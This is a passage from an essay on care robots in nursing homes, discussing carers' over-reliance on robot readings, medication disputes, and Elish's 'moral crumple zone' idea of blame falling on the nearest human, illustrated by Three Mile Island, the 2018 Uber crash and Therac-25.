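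The robot in the video didn't estimate emotions, and nobody took any medicine. A carer who knows a resident well may be harder to sway than an online participant. But she may be tired, and a reading of "calm, 0.95" gives her a reason to go back to the person she was helping. A resident with dementia, who is often told she has forgotten something, might give in even more easily.

One remedy is for the carer to look at the resident and record her own impression before the robot shows its estimate. The home could then count how often she changes her mind, and whether she was right to. This takes time and delays information that might help her, so it suits routine checks better than emergencies. If the robot and a resident disagree about when medication is due, the robot should ask the nurse instead of arguing. It could say, "My schedule lists four and you remember five, so I'll ask the nurse."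 The nurse gets another call and the dose may be a little late, but a child's edit to the calendar won't cause the resident to take it at the wrong time.

### Blame for the nearest person

If a resident comes to harm after a handover, her family will want to know who was responsible, and the carer's name will be on the log. Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

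One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of the cooling water level, and the operators relied on an indirect reading that was misleading. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe where the trouble began.

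In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. A video showed the safety driver looking down just before the crash. The local police chief soon said that Uber would probably not be at fault, and didn't rule out charges against the driver. Two months later, federal investigators said in a preliminary report that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's automatic braking was disabled while it drove itself. The driver may still have been careless. Elish argues that attention went to the driver first, although other people had at least as much control over what the car did.

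Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. The press and the courts focused on the manufacturer. Elish suggests this was partly because the accidents became public only after months of investigation, and partly because the technicians couldn't have known about the fault. Her article deals with public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and doesn't analyse legal liability.

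Her account of autopilots applies most directly to care robots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when a handover goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed. A 30-second deadline for a carer could have the same effect. Suppose a carer is holding a man upright in the bathroom when the robot calls her about another resident. She accepts after four minutes, and by then that resident is outside. The log would record that the robot called on time and the carer responded late.

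The home can make the log fairer by recording how many other calls were open, how many staff were on duty and who approved that number. Before the robot arrives, it should also agree with staff and the manufacturer that a carer isn't at fault for missing a call while she is busy with another resident. But a log that can clear a carer also tracks her throughout the night, and a manager could use it to discipline her for taking a long break. The home may also have to pay more for insurance if it accepts responsibility for its staffing, and a manufacturer may charge more if it accepts responsibility for its software. Carers would still have to answer for some failures, such as switching off the phone to get some sleep, unless needless calls had kept it ringing all night.
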